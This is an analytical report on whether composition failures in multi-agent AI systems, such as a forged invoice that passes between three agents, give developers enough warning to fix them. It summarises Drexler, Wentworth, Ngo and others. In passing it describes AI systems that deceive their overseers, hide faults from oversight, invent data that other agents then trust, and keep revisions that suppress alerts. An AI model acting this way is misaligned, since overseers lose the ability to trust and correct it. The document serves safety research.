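# Do failures of combined AI systems give developers enough warning to fix them?

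## Composition failures, warning shots and the engineering loop

Many AI products combine several parts. A customer-service system, for example, may use one language model to sort incoming messages, another to answer them, a database search, and a service that issues refunds. Even if each part works when engineers test it, the combined system can do harm because of what one part passes to another. How much this matters depends on whether firms fix the problem in time after the first few failures. They will fix these failures as they fix other bugs if the failures are frequent, easy to notice, and cost them money. But repairs will come too late if the worst failures are rare, new in kind, or too large to survive even once. AI safety researchers disagree about which description is accurate.

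The idea of advanced AI as a large collection of cooperating systems comes largely from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Much of the earlier writing had imagined a single agent with its own goals, improving itself until it surpassed people. Drexler instead proposed "comprehensive AI services", a growing pool of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft, with higher-level services calling on lower-level ones. One of the services would be developing new services, so the pool as a whole could come to do whatever a general intelligence could do without any member being one. Agents would be one kind of product among others. Drexler meant the model partly as a description of how firms already develop AI and partly as advice. He also warned that coupled services might develop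 unintended, agent-like behaviour, and he called for research on how to avoid that.

Few organisations were deliberately connecting AI agents to one another in mid-2026, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government that drew on talks with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups. The main exception is coding, where commercial products start several worker agents and give each a piece of the job. Ordinary business use has therefore probably produced little evidence so far on how multi-agent systems fail.

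### Three agents and a false invoice

A *component* is one model, agent, tool or service inside a larger system. An *agent* is an AI model that pursues a task by repeatedly planning, acting through tools and observing the results. *Orchestration* is the software, or the lead agent, that divides work among the components and passes results between them.

Suppose a firm sets up three agents to deal with its suppliers. A research agent reads incoming mail, and testers check that it reports accurately what it finds. A writing agent turns the research notes into a payment request with fields for payee, amount, account number and due date, and testers check that the form matches the notes. A payment agent pays requests that are complete, are for less than $10,000 and come from inside the firm. Testers have sent it forged requests from outside addresses, and it refused every one.

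Now a fraudster emails the firm an invoice for $8,400, in the name of a printing company the firm uses, with a new account number. The research agent correctly reports that an invoice in the printing company's name has arrived by email. The writing agent correctly copies the details into the form, but the form has no field for where the invoice came from. The payment agent receives a complete request, under the limit, from inside the firm, and pays it. No agent broke its specification. The fraud would have failed if the fraudster had written directly to the payment agent, and the other two agents cannot move money. The firm lost $8,400 because the payment agent never received the information that an outsider had supplied the account number, and because nobody had assigned any agent to check whether the firm had ordered any printing.

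This is a *composition failure*, a harmful outcome that comes from how components interact and that testing each component alone would not have shown. If the payment agent had paid an internal request for $84,000, the fault would have been in that agent alone, and testing it would have caught the fault.

Some of the failures in this story already have names. In a "confused deputy" failure, a component that lacks permission to do something gets another component that has permission to do it. Reid and colleagues consider language-model agents especially prone to this, since models generally aren't trained to question the authority behind an instruction. They also describe a "task verification gap", where no component checks the final output against what the user originally wanted.

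### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

An earlier report from the same group, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), makes the general point that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". It gives the everyday example of setting up a new employee, where a personnel agent must coordinate with one agent that grants computer access and another that sets up pay.

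Two recent papers prove that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a three-capability example in which a forbidden capability requires two others at once. One agent has the first and another has the second, so they can reach the forbidden capability together but not alone. An engineer who maps dependencies only as pairs, from one capability to another, will miss this because such a map cannot represent a joint requirement. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines a system as unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a dangerous set, and then constructs agents that are safe on every input when they run alone. Two of these agents together are unsafe exactly when their index numbers match, so testing an agent with non-matching partners gives no hint of what it does with a matching one. These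 proofs show that component tests alone cannot guarantee a combined system is safe, but they do not establish how often such failures occur.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for composition failures in a working agent. The software around the agent rewrites itself with experience, changing the agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. They illustrate the danger with two updates. One adds Bob to a group of people who may open certain bank accounts, and the other adds a new account to the set that the group may open. Each update is harmless alone, but together they let Bob open the new account.

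For each pair of updates, the researchers ran the agent four ways: with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They kept a pair only if the original agent was safe and each update alone left it safe and still good at its task. They counted a composition failure when the run with both updates broke a safety rule and the run's record showed that the violation came from the two updates acting together. No attacker took part. Of the pairs they kept, 22 of 157 failed on AgentDojo, where the agent does simulated banking tasks, 2 of 11 on Agent-SafetyBench, and 19 of 1,243 on Agent Security Bench. They also found 18 cases in which three updates together caused a violation even though each update and each pair had passed.

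The rates range from 1.5% to 18%, and the highest is based on two failures. All the rates come from one model, Qwen3-32B, and from combining parts within one agent rather than separate agents. The experiment is therefore good evidence that composition failures can occur without anyone deliberately causing them, but it is a poor guide to how often they occur in products.

It does make clear why developers cannot simply test every combination beforehand. With three kinds of part and $n$ versions of each, the number of combinations that draw on at least two kinds is

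$$3n^2 + n^3,$$

which is 1,300 when $n$ is 10 and more than a million when $n$ is 100. One further version of any part adds $(1+n)^2 - 1$ combinations, or 120 when $n$ is 10. Older software has the same trouble, under the name of feature interaction. Some bad combinations will appear only in use, and then everything depends on what the developer does about them.

### Why real cases are mixed

On AgentDojo, the filter in that experiment discarded 443 of 600 pairs because the original agent was already unsafe, or because a single update had made it unsafe or worse at its task. Deployed systems have no such filter, so their components arrive with their own faults, and those faults interact. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues say that the failures of a multi-agent system do not break down into failures of its members, but also that many of the failures they list spread or amplify one agent's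 mistake. They cite Barrak's study of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

Their best example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four of these agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list was real, and the group spent four days searching for the contents, even though humans repeatedly told them there were none.

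That may have been partly o3's failure and partly the group's. Language models often invent facts, and a test of o3 alone might well have shown this. But the four days came from a shared file that passed the invention from agent to agent without recording its source. Responsibility is disputable even in a milder case. Reid and colleagues imagine an agent that passes on a travel request accurately but without a departure city. The booking agent assumes the trip starts from the head office, as usual, and buys the wrong ticket. One engineer will blame the agent for guessing, while another will blame the form for letting it guess. Fixing either one is often enough in such cases. It seems best to count as a composition failure only the harm that testing each component alone would have missed.

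### The loop, and what a warning needs

The *engineering loop* is the cycle in which a developer deploys a system, sees what goes wrong, finds the cause, fixes it and deploys again. Drexler lists the steps in developing an AI service in much the same order, from design and testing through deployment to feedback from use and upgrades. In the invoice case, an accountant finds at the end of the month that the company has lost $8,400 on a payment that matches no purchase order. An engineer reads the logs, adds a check against purchase orders and redeploys the agents.

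The loop runs on failures that somebody survives. A *warning shot* is a survivable failure that shares its cause with a much worse one and that someone notices early enough to act on. Writers on AI risk often use the phrase more loosely, for any event that alarms the public or moves governments, but an event can alarm a great many people and leave the cause where it was. For a failure to work as a warning shot in the narrower sense, five things have to hold:

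1. A smaller version of the failure happens, at a cost people can bear.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Someone traces its cause.
4. A party able to fix it has reason to.
5. The fix removes the cause before the large version arrives.

This breakdown is original to this report, which uses it to assess the evidence in later sections. A warning is lost if any one of the conditions fails, even if the others hold.

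Some failures have no smaller version that could serve as a warning. A *one-shot failure* is so large or irreversible that its first occurrence leaves no chance to correct it. Two features of combined systems make such failures more likely. One is *tight coupling*, a link between parts so direct and fast that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. If the payment agent cleared four thousand requests an hour, a month-end check would come long after the money had gone. The other is *common-cause failure*, in which many components fail together because they share a model, a dependency or an input. Reid and colleagues report a comparison by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If ten thousand firms ran the same payment agent, one forged invoice could work on all of them in an afternoon.

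Failures are harder to notice when they cause no harm. If a clerk queries the new account number and stops the payment, that is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If the clerk tells nobody and a larger fraud succeeds by the same route a year later, the stopped payment was also a *forerunner*, a smaller event with the same cause as a later large failure, whether or not anyone noticed it. Older industries have rules that require people to report such events. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats many precursors of large-scale harm as reportable incidents, even when they came nowhere near causing it, and that the National Transportation Safety Board does the same with some malfunctions that hurt no one. The paper finds an earlier definition of an AI incident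 too vague to determine whether a given event counts.

Reid and colleagues describe three ways that tracing a cause can fail. The record may have gaps. It may be complete but not show which step was decisive. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better logs help with the first two problems but not the third. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book on the danger of superhuman AI, claims more broadly that nobody can analyse in detail what goes wrong inside an AI, because developers grow these systems rather than craft them. That objection is strongest when the cause lies inside a single model. A developer can trace the false invoice without examining the inside of any model, because everything relevant is in the messages between the agents and in a form with a missing field.

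Even after a failure has been traced to its cause, someone needs a motive to fix it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race to build artificial general intelligence, in which each developer weighs the payoff from leading, $L$, against the payoff from following, $F$. A disaster harms leader and follower equally, so its cost appears in both payoffs and cancels at the point where $L = F$. In this model, a warning shot that convinces everyone a disaster would be worse than they thought changes almost nothing unless it also leads to something that alters the payoffs, such as liability rules. This result assumes that both sides share the damage equally. It doesn't apply when a firm pays a false invoice, because the firm bears the loss itself.

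A firm can appear to meet the last condition without removing the cause of the failure. The firm could block the fraudster's account number, close the ticket and then pay the next forged invoice because it names a different account. Removing the cause takes a change such as the purchase-order check, and the firm has to make it before somebody tries the same fraud for $8 million. Little is settled about how this step works for larger AI failures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists how a warning shot leads to useful change among its open questions, and suggests historical case studies as one way to study it.

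### What hangs on the answer

AI safety researchers are few, so their choice of problems matters. If the engineering loop corrects composition failures on its own, research on those failures adds little, perhaps bringing fixes forward by a few months. The researchers' effort may then be better spent on aligning single models, which means getting one model to act as its developers and users intend. That work also helps combined systems, since many of their failures begin with one component's mistake.

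If the engineering loop does not correct the worst composition failures, aligning each model would not be enough, because sound parts can still combine badly, and firms would have no earlier losses to prompt them to do the work in advance. The loop may also deal well with some failures and badly with others. The remedy would then depend on which condition fails. Failures that nobody notices call for monitoring and reporting rules, while failures that nobody has reason to fix call for liability.

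*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers on how to validate AI agents, four-fifths of them from 2025 and 2026. The largest group, 105 papers, evaluates behaviour. Only 14 deal mainly with whether a system that passed its tests stays acceptable as its memory, software and surroundings change, which is close to what the engineering loop has to catch after deployment. The count doesn't measure quality, and firms may do a good deal of this work without publishing it, so the small number of papers is only weak evidence of neglect.

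## The case that ordinary engineering will correct them

One can argue that ordinary engineering will correct the failures of combined AI systems. Developers build these systems from parts they have tested and avoid arrangements that have surprised them before. Some faults still reach customers, but because many customers run similar systems, one of them encounters each fault early, and the developer then fixes it for all of them. Developers pay for these repairs because customers abandon unreliable products. AI also improves gradually, so problems appear in weaker systems before stronger ones can do great damage.

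Three writers each defend part of this argument, but none spells out the step about losing customers. Drexler defends the parts about testing and pooled experience. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, argues in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) that small failures will come before catastrophic ones and that researchers will learn from them, but he was talking about single AI systems that turn against people, not combinations of services. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that people should usually wait for a problem to take concrete form before working on it. All three made these arguments in 2019, before firms sold agents built on large language models.

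### Testing the parts and the whole

Drexler accepts that composition failures will happen. He writes that developers can build almost any mechanism out of stable, well-optimised components, so some configurations could behave in unexpected, harmful ways. But he argues that "we can expect and encourage" developers to notice and avoid the kinds of architecture that produce surprises, perhaps with the help of AI tools that examine a proposed design. In the invoice case, a developer might learn to distrust any design in which an agent authorised to make payments takes instructions from an agent that reads outside mail. The same lesson would apply to refunds and payroll.

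"Expect and encourage" combines a forecast with advice, and the advice would be unnecessary if the forecast were certain. Drexler's claim is also comparative. He says that avoiding bad emergent behaviour in a system of stable components is more tractable than controlling a self-modifying AI that may act as an adversary. This could be true even if the easier problem is hard.

He also argues that correcting failures should be easier when a system consists of separate components. Developers can test each component and the assembled system, and keep using the parts that have held up. They can limit what information a component receives and how much it keeps, and monitor what passes between components. Testing a component on its own also gives clearer results than testing the same ability inside an agent with its own goals, because such an agent might have an incentive to deceive its testers.

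Drexler would add independent AI systems that review designs, attack them to find weaknesses, and propose alternatives. He calls diversity among these systems essential. A reviewer with the same blind spots as the system under review will miss the same faults. But diversity may be hard to arrange, because Kim and colleagues found that different language models often make the same mistake.

The argument also assumes that the components don't change after developers test them. The self-revising agent that Zhang and colleagues studied doesn't meet that condition. A developer could freeze such a system and test each revision as a new product, but would lose some of the speed that makes self-revision attractive.

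Drexler expects feedback from systems in use to help catch problems missed before release. This feedback includes people's criticism and advice as well as records of success and failure. He also expects AI systems to ask people for help when they can tell that people would care about a decision but can't tell whether they would approve. For example, the payment agent might ask a clerk about an unfamiliar account number. A single firm would tire of answering such questions all day, but if ten thousand firms share the answers, each firm answers very few.

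### One error among ten thousand agents

Drexler's example of pooled experience is the self-driving car. Tesla was then making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. A central team learned from all the cars and sent improved software back, so the cars did not have to learn individually. Together, $N$ vehicles gather a given amount of experience in $1/N$ of the time one vehicle would need. Drexler concludes that if developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, the probability that any one agent encounters a given error is at most $1/N$.

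He states this bound without deriving it, but the derivation is short. Let $p_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ ever meets the error. If the developer repairs every agent as soon as the error first occurs, at most one agent can meet it, and so

$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N \le 1.$$

If the agents are alike and do similar work, each has the same probability $p$ of meeting that error. Then $Np \le 1$, so $p \le 1/N$. With 10,000 agents, $p$ is at most one in 10,000.

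Real repairs take time. Suppose each agent meets the error at a rate of $r$ times a day, and the developer needs $T$ days after the first occurrence to get a repair to everyone. During those days the agents go on meeting the error at a combined rate of $Nr$, so the expected total is about

$$1 + NrT.$$

At a rate of 0.0001 per agent per day, one agent working alone would go about 27 years between such errors, but 10,000 agents together would average one a day. With a repair time of 14 days, the formula gives 1 + 14, or about 15 errors, compared with about 365 in a year without repair. If each error is a false invoice for $8,400, the firms together lose about $126,000 instead of $3.1 million.

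Dividing by $N$ gives each agent's share, $1/N + rT$. Only the first term shrinks as the number of agents grows. In the example, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.0014, so most of the remaining risk to each firm comes from the two-week delay. With more than about 700 agents ($1/(rT)$), the delay contributes more to that risk than the first occurrence does.

The count starts when somebody recognises the error. An accountant who checks payments once a month may add 30 days to $T$, raising the total to 45. If people recognise only a fraction $q$ of the occurrences as errors, the developer hears of the problem after an average of $1/q$ occurrences, and the total becomes $1/q + NrT$. If nobody ever recognises the error, the agents keep making it, no matter how many firms take part.

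### When agents fail together

The calculation so far assumes that the agents fail separately, which they would not do if one forged invoice went to all 10,000 firms at once. Suppose that an event which causes one agent to fail also causes each of the others to fail with probability $c$. The expected number of failures from that single event is

$$1 + c(N - 1),$$

and all of them happen before anyone can repair anything. Each agent's risk from the event is now close to $c$, and adding more agents no longer reduces it. A common-cause failure therefore breaks the $1/N$ bound. The table shows how the number of failures changes when there are 10,000 agents and, where agents fail separately, each meets the error at a rate of 0.0001 a day.

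| Situation | Expected failures |
|---|---|
| Agents fail separately, instant repair | 1 |
| Agents fail separately, repair in 14 days | 15 |
| The same, with a month before anyone notices | 45 |
| Repair in 14 days, but people recognise only 1 failure in 50 | 64 |
| One event hits 1% of the other agents at once | 101 |
| One event hits half of the other agents at once | about 5,000 |

Pooling makes agents more likely to fail from a common cause. A central developer can repair every agent quickly because the agents run the same software. Drexler counts it as an advantage that developers can reproduce a learned skill with just a download, but the download also reproduces the skill's flaws. An update can also introduce a new fault in every agent at once. As a safeguard, Drexler proposes testing upgraded software before release. He expects these tests to deal with errors that agents meet routinely,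 and leaves rare events to updates made after they occur.

For composition failures, $N$ may also be much smaller than it looks. Ten thousand firms might use the same payment agent but connect it to different mail readers and form writers. If the firms were spread evenly over the 1,300 combinations counted earlier, about eight would use each one. The bound for a fault in one combination is then about 1/8, and at the same daily rate those eight firms would take about three and a half years to encounter the fault for the first time. The real situation is probably better, because firms cluster around popular products and one repair, such as a check against purchase orders, can cover many combinations. But a component's long safety record can still be weak evidence about an unusual use of it.

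The first occurrence also has to be survivable. The bound limits the risk to each agent, not the chance that the error happens somewhere. If a single agent would meet an error once in 27,000 years, a group of 10,000 agents has about a 31% chance of meeting it within one year. If the error costs one firm $8,400, the other 9,999 get the repair without suffering the loss. But if the first occurrence is a one-shot failure, $1/N$ is only the chance that a particular agent caused it.

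### Why firms would pay for the repair

People tend to take the commercial argument for granted because it is simple. Drexler comes close to it when he writes that the scope, quality, reliability and accessibility of AI services are what matter in practice. He also says that guiding an application towards human purposes is part of making a useful product, not an added burden.

A vendor can have a strong financial reason to fix a fault, as some invented figures show. Suppose it sells the invoice system to 10,000 firms for $2,000 a year each. At the rate used above, an unrepaired fault hits about 365 customers in a year. If half of them cancel, the vendor loses $365,000 in annual revenue, far more than the cost of two weeks of an engineer's time. The vendor will make the repair even if no regulator requires it and it has no special concern for safety. For frequent failures that customers can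 see, this seems to me the most convincing part of the case.

The argument weakens as failures become rarer. If the fault occurred a thousand times less often, it would hit one customer every two or three years, and the expected loss of revenue would fall to about $365 a year. A vendor considering only revenue would leave the fault in place, even if it would ruin the customer it eventually hit. Fear of a lawsuit or bad publicity might change the decision. The argument also assumes that the person harmed is a customer, but it may be someone else.

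Drexler points out that competition can even reward harmful behaviour. If developers compete on demand for their systems' advice, the most appealing advice will win, and it will often be harmful. He also mentions AI systems that make games more addictive or surround people with comfortable opinions. Users welcome these systems, so they don't leave. Competition could also discourage safety checks. If checking purchase orders holds up honest invoices every week, the vendor may lose more customers by adding the check than by allowing an occasional fraud.

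### Small failures before large ones

Shah told AI Impacts that AI systems will probably have smaller failures before they have any that cause extinction. He expected researchers to learn from the smaller failures and fix their causes. He acknowledged that others expect developers to patch the visible symptom and redeploy, but he cited the large amount of fairness research that followed once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. Developers kept using the systems during that research, and Shah thought this was right because the benefits outweighed the harm.

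The example shows that researchers respond to a failure once someone has pointed it out. It is weaker evidence that they remove the cause, since Shah did not claim that researchers had made the systems fair. He said that historical case studies of how AI researchers handle problems could change his mind.

Shah gave an "extremely rough" 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against humanity, even if people focused on the long-term future did no extra work. He thought any such extinction would almost certainly involve an AI deceiving people, and said he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system doing so. When an interviewer asked whether researchers might mistake early deception for an ordinary error, Shah found the idea strange but said he had no particular argument that it couldn't happen.

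Shah's optimism depends most on gradual progress. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at perhaps 70% or more, though he had little confidence in that figure. He also considered it entirely possible that firms would build an economy of AI systems that outperform people, and that people would gradually hand over control until they had little say, without any system deceiving them. His 90% does not cover this danger, which is the closest thing in the interview to a composition failure.

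Hanson favors waiting because people will know more later and can then use the resources they save now. He told AI Impacts to imagine asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or addiction to social media. He acknowledged that early work would make sense if AI arrived suddenly and in one place, because there would be no later chance to influence it. But he thought people overestimated how likely this was, since most innovation consists of many small improvements. He cited the speed and energy efficiency of the best locomotives, which rose fairly smoothly over time.

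In 2019, Hanson believed that human-level AI was at least a century away. His case for waiting is weaker for composition failures today. He said that useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs, and researchers can now study the designs of products made of several agents, which developers already sell. Even in 2019, he wanted a few people, perhaps a dozen, to keep asking whether it was time to start that work.

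Neither man shows that gradual progress in AI produces a gradual series of failures. A firm can connect two mature services and create a fault that neither had alone, even if the underlying models have not improved. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the worst failures will happen without smaller ones first, and smooth progress in AI capabilities would not by itself prove him wrong.

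### Services that begin to act like an agent

Drexler's largest concession is his warning that coupled services might come to behave like an agent. He sees no sharp line between agents and other systems, or between deliberately pursuing a goal and reacting in ways that selection has shaped. Elsewhere he singles out tightly coupled research and development components as a place where "radically unsafe agent behaviors might arise unintentionally".

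Suppose one service proposes ways to increase sales, another carries them out, and a third directs more work to the proposals that succeeded. The group can keep selecting whatever raises sales, including methods its owners would reject, even if no service plans beyond its own task. An engineer could inspect each service and find no such aim. Feedback from use might make the problem worse if it consists of sales figures.

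Drexler therefore asks for research on how to design stable and transparent systems, and on what characterises systems that could develop agent-like behaviour. Richard Ngo, who wrote *Comments on CAIS* (2019) after several conversations with him, reports that Drexler wants safety researchers to make the emergent properties of service systems a main subject of study, and to treat safety as a series of continuing adjustments rather than a problem to solve in one attempt. So Drexler, who has done the most to advance the engineering view, still thinks researchers should work on composition failures.

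Ngo's main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He argues that many tasks don't divide neatly. Writing his own comments, for example, required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind throughout. Developers can let an AI learn how its internal parts should work together, but people may not understand the result. Ngo expects systems restricted to arrangements that people can understand to be outcompeted.

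Ngo also doubts that the service that combines the others could remain narrow. Such an overseer would need broad knowledge of the world, and it might have to follow complicated plans over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer itself from bounded services. If so, they disagree about whether that design could compete. Drexler's report supports this guess. In it, he describes coordination as one more service and says that systems trained for focused tasks can also fill management roles.

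Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) replies to Ngo and Shah, who had also predicted that a single system trained as a whole would eventually outperform a structured collection of services. He reads Drexler and his critics as agreeing that the interfaces between services are easier to see and control than their insides, but disagreeing about whether efficiency will merge services into large, opaque units. Hanson compares the prediction that services will merge with the old prediction that a few giant firms would take over each industry. Firms do keep work in-house when it needs close coordination or is hard to write a contract for, but otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient. He thinks AI writers too readily assume that the history of business and software no longer applies.

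That history gives some reason to expect separate services to last, though how firms divide work among people may be a poor guide to how developers divide it among models. Whether services stay separate matters for correcting failures, because engineers traced the false invoice through messages between agents. If a developer merged those agents into one model, the system might still lack the check but no longer produce the messages.

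Ngo also expects firms to remove people to save time and money. A chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it will seem unnecessary, and the owners may then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Firms would also lose some of the people most likely to notice that something had gone wrong.

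Even so, Ngo thinks that superintelligent services would be much less likely than unified agents to cause an existential catastrophe. He concludes, with less confidence than in his other claims, that technical researchers should mostly study agents, because a large risk is easier to reduce by a given number of percentage points. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 points, which is more than the 4.5 points removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths. He makes an exception if research on services proves significantly more tractable. Research on composition failures in present-day products may well be, since researchers can assemble such systems and run them thousands of times without waiting for superintelligence.

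## The case that the worst ones arrive without a smaller one first

Researchers can run today's combined products thousands of times, but this helps only if the failures they see resemble the ones they most need to prevent. Some writers on AI risk doubt that the two will be alike. They expect ordinary engineering to fix failures like false invoices but leave a few much worse ones that nobody has had a chance to practise on. If they are right, a long list of successful repairs would be poor evidence about the remaining danger.

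### Four ways to get no warning

Arguments for this view often conflate four claims. A failure may be too rare to have happened yet, new because the system has just changed, irreversible the first time it happens, or so gradual that no single event stands out. These possibilities violate different conditions for a warning shot, so they call for different remedies.

Rare failures don't meet the first condition, that a smaller version happens. Suppose the payment agent pays a bill twice only when a bank transfer times out, the supplier has just changed its name, and the clerk who looks for duplicates is away. The fault has been there since the first day, but the three events may not coincide in several years of use. Developers would be more likely to find the fault if the system had more customers or if engineers looked for such combinations.

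Once a firm changes its system, its old records describe one it no longer runs. For example, a firm that had paid invoices safely for five years may have replaced its orchestration software last week. Smaller failures may well follow the change, so the condition most at risk is the fifth, that a repair comes before the large failure. A vendor can allow more time for a repair by releasing the new software to fifty customers before releasing it to ten thousand.

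Irreversibility also breaks the first condition, but in a different way. A first version of the failure happens, and nobody can bear the loss. Losing money permanently isn't enough to break the condition. The firm won't get the $8,400 back, but it can still add a check. If the first forged invoice had emptied all its accounts, the firm would not have survived to learn from it.

Slow failures do not meet the second condition, that someone notices. Suppose the firm's agents pay slightly more for printing each month because the suppliers' agents have learned what prices they will accept. No single payment looks wrong. By the time an accountant compares five years of prices, the firm may have let go of everyone who knew how to buy printing, and it may be too late to fix the problem.

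Evidence for one of these claims can count against another. For example, a failure that builds over ten years leaves ten years of data for anyone measuring the right thing, whereas a failure caused by last week's update leaves almost none.

### Wentworth on what the loop misses

Wentworth (2022) makes the general argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He agrees with defenders of ordinary engineering that iterative design works well in most technical fields, and he thinks humanity probably survives if it works for AI. He concludes that the futures in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones where iterative design fails, so researchers who want to reduce that risk should concentrate on those. He is writing about alignment in general and does not discuss faults that arise between components.

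Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose the engineering loop works in 900 of 1,000 possible futures and fails in the other 100. If catastrophe follows in 1 of the 900 and in 20 of the 100, then 20 of the 21 catastrophes come from futures where the loop failed, even though it usually works. That share supports Wentworth's advice about where to look, but it doesn't measure the total danger. If the loop failed in only 10 futures and catastrophe followed in 2 of them, most catastrophes would still come from failures of the loop, but there would be about 3 in total instead of 21.

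The argument is also partly true by definition. If "the loop works" means that people fix each fault before it kills them, any deaths must occur where the loop fails. So the argument depends a good deal on whether his examples of failure are plausible.

He mentions two routes his readers will already know. AI capabilities might jump suddenly, so that developers have to get the first system after the jump right on the first try. Or an AI might behave well to deceive the people watching it. He considers other routes more robust, and the simplest is that people hide problems without meaning to. In his example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard. Some developers fix errors, but it is easier to stop the program from reporting them, so the dashboard shows fewer errors even as the product gets worse.

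Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same defect. In this common training method, people rate a model's behaviour and training reinforces whatever they rated well, including mistakes they overlooked. Training therefore removes some problems and makes the rest harder to see. He argues this happens even with weak models. Something similar could happen in a combined system that revises its own software, like the agent Zhang and colleagues studied. If the system kept whichever revisions led to fewer alerts, it might keep one that stopped the payment agent from querying odd invoices.

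People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. It works as promised, and he publishes the plans without asking whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. Testing it as a generator would not have prompted him to ask. Testers of combined systems can make the same mistake if they check that each agent does its job but never ask what an outsider could get the whole system to do.

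Drexler proposes using independent AI systems to look for such dangers. Wentworth replies with a story about a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One AI adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another says that making it is a ritual that lets his enemy see distant places. The lord would need years of chemistry to tell which is right. The story is persuasive when a warning is hard to check, but less so when a reviewer warns that the payment agent will pay a forged invoice, because the developer can test that by sending it one.

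His example of slow feedback is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. No laboratory test would have exposed the harm, because the test would have had to run for decades on a large population.

He comes closest to discussing composition when he quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argues that trial and error can teach a system to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help Bob work out whether he should. He expects firms, investors and police forces to keep improving what they can measure, such as profit or reported crime, while those measures stop tracking what they care about. People correct the measures for a while, but eventually millions of systems pursuing simple goals defeat the larger attempts at repair. This can happen without any single system being at fault, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

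### Does this prove too much?

Wentworth says organisations already reward people for hiding problems all the time. Employees needn't intend to hide anything, since an organisation tends to keep whatever practices put problems out of sight. The public often learns of a problem only after a disaster. Wentworth anticipates the objection that humanity has survived this so far, and replies that it has done so only because the human species is hard to wipe out with twentieth-century technology.

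That answer defends his argument only for failures that leave nobody able to respond. If a hidden fault bankrupts one firm, other firms hear about it and can repair their own systems. For failures well short of extinction, such as a composition failure that costs one firm $50 million, the loop may still work, though late and after great losses.

The word "only" is doubtful too. Nuclear weapons are twentieth-century technology and could kill a large part of humanity, yet none had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, according to *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009). Careful design may be part of the reason. But the political scientist Scott Sagan collected many alarming near misses in the handling of these weapons, and Leveson and colleagues note that these could be evidence of either strong defences or luck.

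*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, raises the same objection about a single AI. Its author imagines a human-level system that developers have trained to accept correction, though imperfectly, and asks whether an extremely careful team could keep improving it until it accepted correction reliably. The author guesses at a 25% chance of ruin from a sudden jump in capability, 50% from deception or hidden problems, and 70% from confusion about the goal. If these are independent, the chance of escaping all three is

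$$0.75 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 0.11.$$

Wentworth's critic defends iteration but gives it about a one in nine chance of working. He and Wentworth disagree about whether anyone can know in advance that it will fail. Wentworth is sure it will, while his critic thinks other fields have made progress on problems just as stubborn.

A commenter under the reply who sides with Wentworth mostly rejects the comparison. The commenter argues that fields that make progress have some way around the difficulty, such as a market where a fair share of buyers can recognise a faulty product. That exception covers many composition failures, because a firm can see that it has paid a false invoice even if it understands nothing about agents. Like the commercial argument for repairs, it doesn't cover harm to bystanders or faults that buyers welcome.

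### A general intelligence made of weaker agents

Applying Wentworth's argument to combined systems requires a reason to think the combination would produce something without precedent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) offers one. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as a single model, which its developer can test before release. The paper's "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that a network of weaker agents might reach that level first.

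Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third runs the calculations. An orchestrator assigns the work and assembles a report that no single agent could have produced. Shared communication standards let agents find one another and pass work along, and cost also pushes firms toward combining specialized agents, because a cheap specialist is often good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive. If connecting them becomes nearly free, they think the network could grow more complex faster than people can build safeguards for it.

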